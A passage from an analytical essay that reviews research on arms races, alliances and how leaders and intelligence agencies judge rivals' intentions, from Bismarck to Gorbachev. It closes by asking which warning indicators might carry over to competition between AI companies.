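Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result for serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Wallace's multiplication could give a high score when only one side was arming very fast. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair separately, so two wars supplied much of his evidence. When Diehl measured arms races differently and recounted the disputes, the link nearly disappeared.

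Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The table includes one of her tests, which applies Diehl's measure to a larger set of major-power disputes.

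| Study | War after an arms race | War without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 13 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 2.6 |

The last column divides the share of wars that followed an arms race by the share of peaceful disputes that did. On Sample's figures, learning of an arms race would raise an estimated 10% chance of war to about 23%, a real change but far from proof. Diehl's figures rest on very few cases. If one of his three arms-race wars had ended peacefully, the war rate for arms-race disputes would have been 15%, hardly different from the 12% for other disputes.

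Sample's counts also show why studying only wars is misleading. Of the disputes that followed arms races, 39, or about three-quarters, ended without war. A historian who looked only at her 31 wars would miss these disputes, find an arms race before 14 of the wars, nearly half, and might conclude that arms races are extremely dangerous.

Even these data begin with disputes, so they omit arms races that never led to one. They count wars regardless of who started them, whereas the reader of an assurance wants to know whether one particular state will attack. Nearly all the early research covered major powers, as Sample (2002) points out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, so it is a poor guide to a conflict like the one between Israel and Egypt.

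A link between arms races and war doesn't show that arms races cause war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urged researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it. Their arms race would then be a useful warning for outsiders, but a treaty limiting their weapons would do little to keep the peace while both still wanted the province.

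Research on alliances gives a clearer result, at least when the terms of the alliance are known. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds sorted alliances from 1816 to 1944 by what they obliged their members to do. States were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if an ally had promised to help them attack, or if another state had promised to stay neutral.

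Leeds's finding suggests that neutrality promises, though they sound peaceful, deserve more suspicion than defence pacts. Bethmann asked Britain for one in 1912, and Hitler obtained one from Stalin nine days before he attacked Poland. The finding helps explain why Grey's officials were wary, but it doesn't prove that Bethmann was planning a war, since a country with enemies on two sides has defensive reasons to want fewer of them.

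*The Steps to War* (2008), by Paul Senese and John Vasquez, finds that a dispute is more likely to lead to war if it concerns territory, if both sides have outside allies, if they have clashed repeatedly and if they are in an arms race. The danger grows as these conditions accumulate. Alliances fit this pattern well up to 1945, but during the Cold War their link to war weakened or even reversed, possibly because of nuclear weapons. An analyst in 1983 who relied on the record before 1945 would therefore have put too much weight on the existence of two armed alliances.

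### How leaders and intelligence services read the evidence

An indicator is useful only if the people in charge pay attention to it. To find out what persuaded them, Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to compare British views of Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Two common theories are that observers judge intentions mainly by changes in military strength, and that they judge them by costly acts, such as invading a country or signing an arms treaty. She expected instead that leaders would rely on whatever seemed vivid or fitted their own theories, and intelligence services on what they were best at counting.

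Carter's advisers saw the same Soviet actions and disagreed about nearly all of them. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought Moscow was following a larger plan, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was only taking advantage of opportunities. That February Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet weapons, although the arsenal was growing.

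Carter wavered between them until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then said that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more dramatically than anything else during his time in office. The invasion was a costly act, but Carter was also personally offended. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June and thought they understood each other. He considered Brezhnev's explanation of the invasion an insult to his intelligence. Vance still believed that Moscow's main motive was defensive.

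American intelligence estimates in the same years were based mostly on Soviet military strength. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was more confident in its power expected it to be more aggressive. The British chiefs of staff had reasoned similarly in the 1930s, treating the date when Germany would be ready for war as a guide to when it might start one. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted, almost to the month, that war would come in the autumn of 1939.

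Under Reagan, the views of leaders and intelligence agencies diverged further. Reagan gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits, though this required very little sacrifice from Gorbachev. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, also took account of steps that required more sacrifice, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan and, in mid-1988, Gorbachev's proposals for contested elections and an independent judiciary. The intelligence agencies did not change their view of Soviet aims in their estimates until mid-1989.

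Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not ask who was right, but the table at the start of this section helps answer that. Personal impressions served Reagan well and Chamberlain badly, while American analysts were slow to recognize changes in the late 1980s because they relied on counting weapons. The analysts' estimates were also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict future Soviet forces, then treated those forecasts as evidence of intentions.

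Her evidence has some gaps. In all three cases a democracy was judging a dictatorship, because dictatorships' records are harder to obtain. Weinberger's papers were still secret when she wrote. The British chiefs of staff left political intelligence to the Foreign Office, so their attention to numbers may partly reflect their job rather than a habit of mind.

Leaders who take private conversations seriously aren't necessarily naive. Trager gives an example from 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's government replied, as gently as possible, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private and easy to send, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Bismarck had risked turning Russia against him, which he would have had little reason to do if he had not cared what happened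 to Austria. The British Foreign Office's printed despatches from the decades before 1914, which Trager used in his later book *Diplomacy* (2017), show officials drawing conclusions from similar exchanges.

The same model gives a reason to worry about silence. A state determined to fight may avoid saying so, even when a clear warning could make its opponent give way, because the opponent might prepare instead. Hitler's silence in June 1941 served to keep Stalin from preparing, though Hitler was not hoping for him to give way.

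Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, measured the effect of words and actions more systematically. They studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of West Berlin. Using software to classify more than 18,000 declassified documents, they tracked week by week what Moscow and East Germany said in public and in private, and how determined the White House thought the Soviets were. Actions affected American views more than statements did, and private statements more than public ones.

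That order is surprising, because theories of costly signals usually treat public statements as more credible. Katagiri and Min think noise explains it. An American monitoring service logged over 10,700 Soviet public items about Berlin in those years, but only 13 of 172 meetings of the US National Security Council explicitly discussed Berlin or Germany. Public statements were also harder to interpret because they had to satisfy several audiences.

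The study measured how resolved the Soviets seemed, though, not whether Americans believed Soviet promises of peace, which are less risky to make than threats. It also covered only one crisis, which ended without war.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a reader's existing opinions. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, used two experiments with members of the American public to study reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly concessions reassured mainly the people who had been least worried to begin with, while more worried people tended not to change their minds, so opinions moved further apart. Bayes' rule implies that a concession should reassure both groups if a peaceful state is more likely than a hostile one to make it. If it is three times as likely, someone who thought peace 60% likely should move to 82%, and someone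 who thought it 20% likely should move to 43%.

Politicians may behave in the same way. In a 2018 experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that public threats and military mobilisation both made a foreign leader seem more resolved. The size of the effect depended on the politician's general outlook on foreign policy, while military experience made little difference. Neither experiment put anyone's country at risk, and ministers have advisers who can argue with them. But Weinberger had plenty of advisers and still wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

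### Can a great power's intentions be known?

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, published in the winter of 2014–15, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can almost never be confident that others mean them no harm. He reasons that outsiders cannot see what leaders are thinking, and that what they can observe, including a state's ideology, institutions, weapons and past conduct, is compatible with both good and bad intentions. In a 2021 book he looked at periods when relations were unusually good, such as the end of the Cold War, and concluded that even then governments remained very uncertain about each other's intentions.

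Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, replying to the article, objected mainly that evidence can be valuable without bringing certainty. A hypothetical concession that lowers the chance of hostility from 40% to 10% leaves plenty of doubt, but it may still justify signing a treaty or cutting a budget. In the same exchange, Mark Haas and John Owen defended ideology and domestic institutions as evidence, and Gorbachev's effect on Reagan in 1988 gives them some support.

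The comparative table also gives Rosato some support. From 1935 to 1938, Hitler's actions fitted limited aims almost as well as unlimited ones. Yarhi-Milo notes that five days after the Berlin Wall opened, an American intelligence estimate still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on western Europe. Some of the analysts' caution was bias, but they also could not know who would be running the Soviet Union in five years.

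But some readers in the table reached confident and correct conclusions, including Chamberlain after Prague and Washington in February 2022. Both recognised hostility, which is easier to establish than good intentions because one act can expose an aggressor, but no single act can prove that a state will never become one. The only clear success in recognising peaceful intentions is Reagan and Shultz's reading of Gorbachev, and that was a judgement about one leader. Rosato's claim therefore applies much more strongly to lasting goodwill than to an attack in the coming weeks.

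How much Rosato's claim matters depends on what the government judging its rival stands to lose. The Allies had reason to act on even a 2% chance of a German atomic bomb, so hardly any evidence could have reassured them in 1942, and Rosato's argument fits their case. A government that needs to act only when the chance of a threat is above 20% can often get the reassurance it needs, so Glaser and Kydd's argument fits its case better.

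### Which indicators carry over to technology races

The figures for arms races came from states that were building up armies and navies and could fight each other, so they can't show how likely a company is to break a promise when it buys more chips. A general build-up is weak evidence in both settings, though, because data centres, like fleets, also have harmless uses.

Most of the best military indicators have no equivalent for laboratories, because a laboratory can start a secret project without moving blood supplies or recalling ships. Outsiders could watch for engineers moving off products that earn money, or for a company ending its evaluators' access shortly before a large training run. Each can have an ordinary commercial explanation, and nobody yet has a record of how often they happen for harmless reasons.

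Late warning is also less useful in a technology race. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, caution that once a technology is in use, it may be too late to shape how people apply it. Israel could still mobilise and recover after Marwan's message, but a laboratory that learns of a rival's breakthrough on the day of its release may be unable to catch up. Those reading the indicators will therefore have to rely more on early and ambiguous signs, which makes needless alarms more likely.

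Concessions and contradictions apply better to AI companies. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory resembles the American inspectors who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, and a precise promise, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, gives the evaluator something to check. Rivals could still repeat Henderson's mistake by checking whether a company keeps a promise it has no wish to break, while the company races ahead in some other way.

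The people judging these promises will probably have the same habits as the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied. The heads of the main AI companies deal with one another directly, as Trump and Xi do, and may trust their impressions of one another more than any count of chips. Intelligence services and outside analysts will be tempted to rely on what they can count instead.
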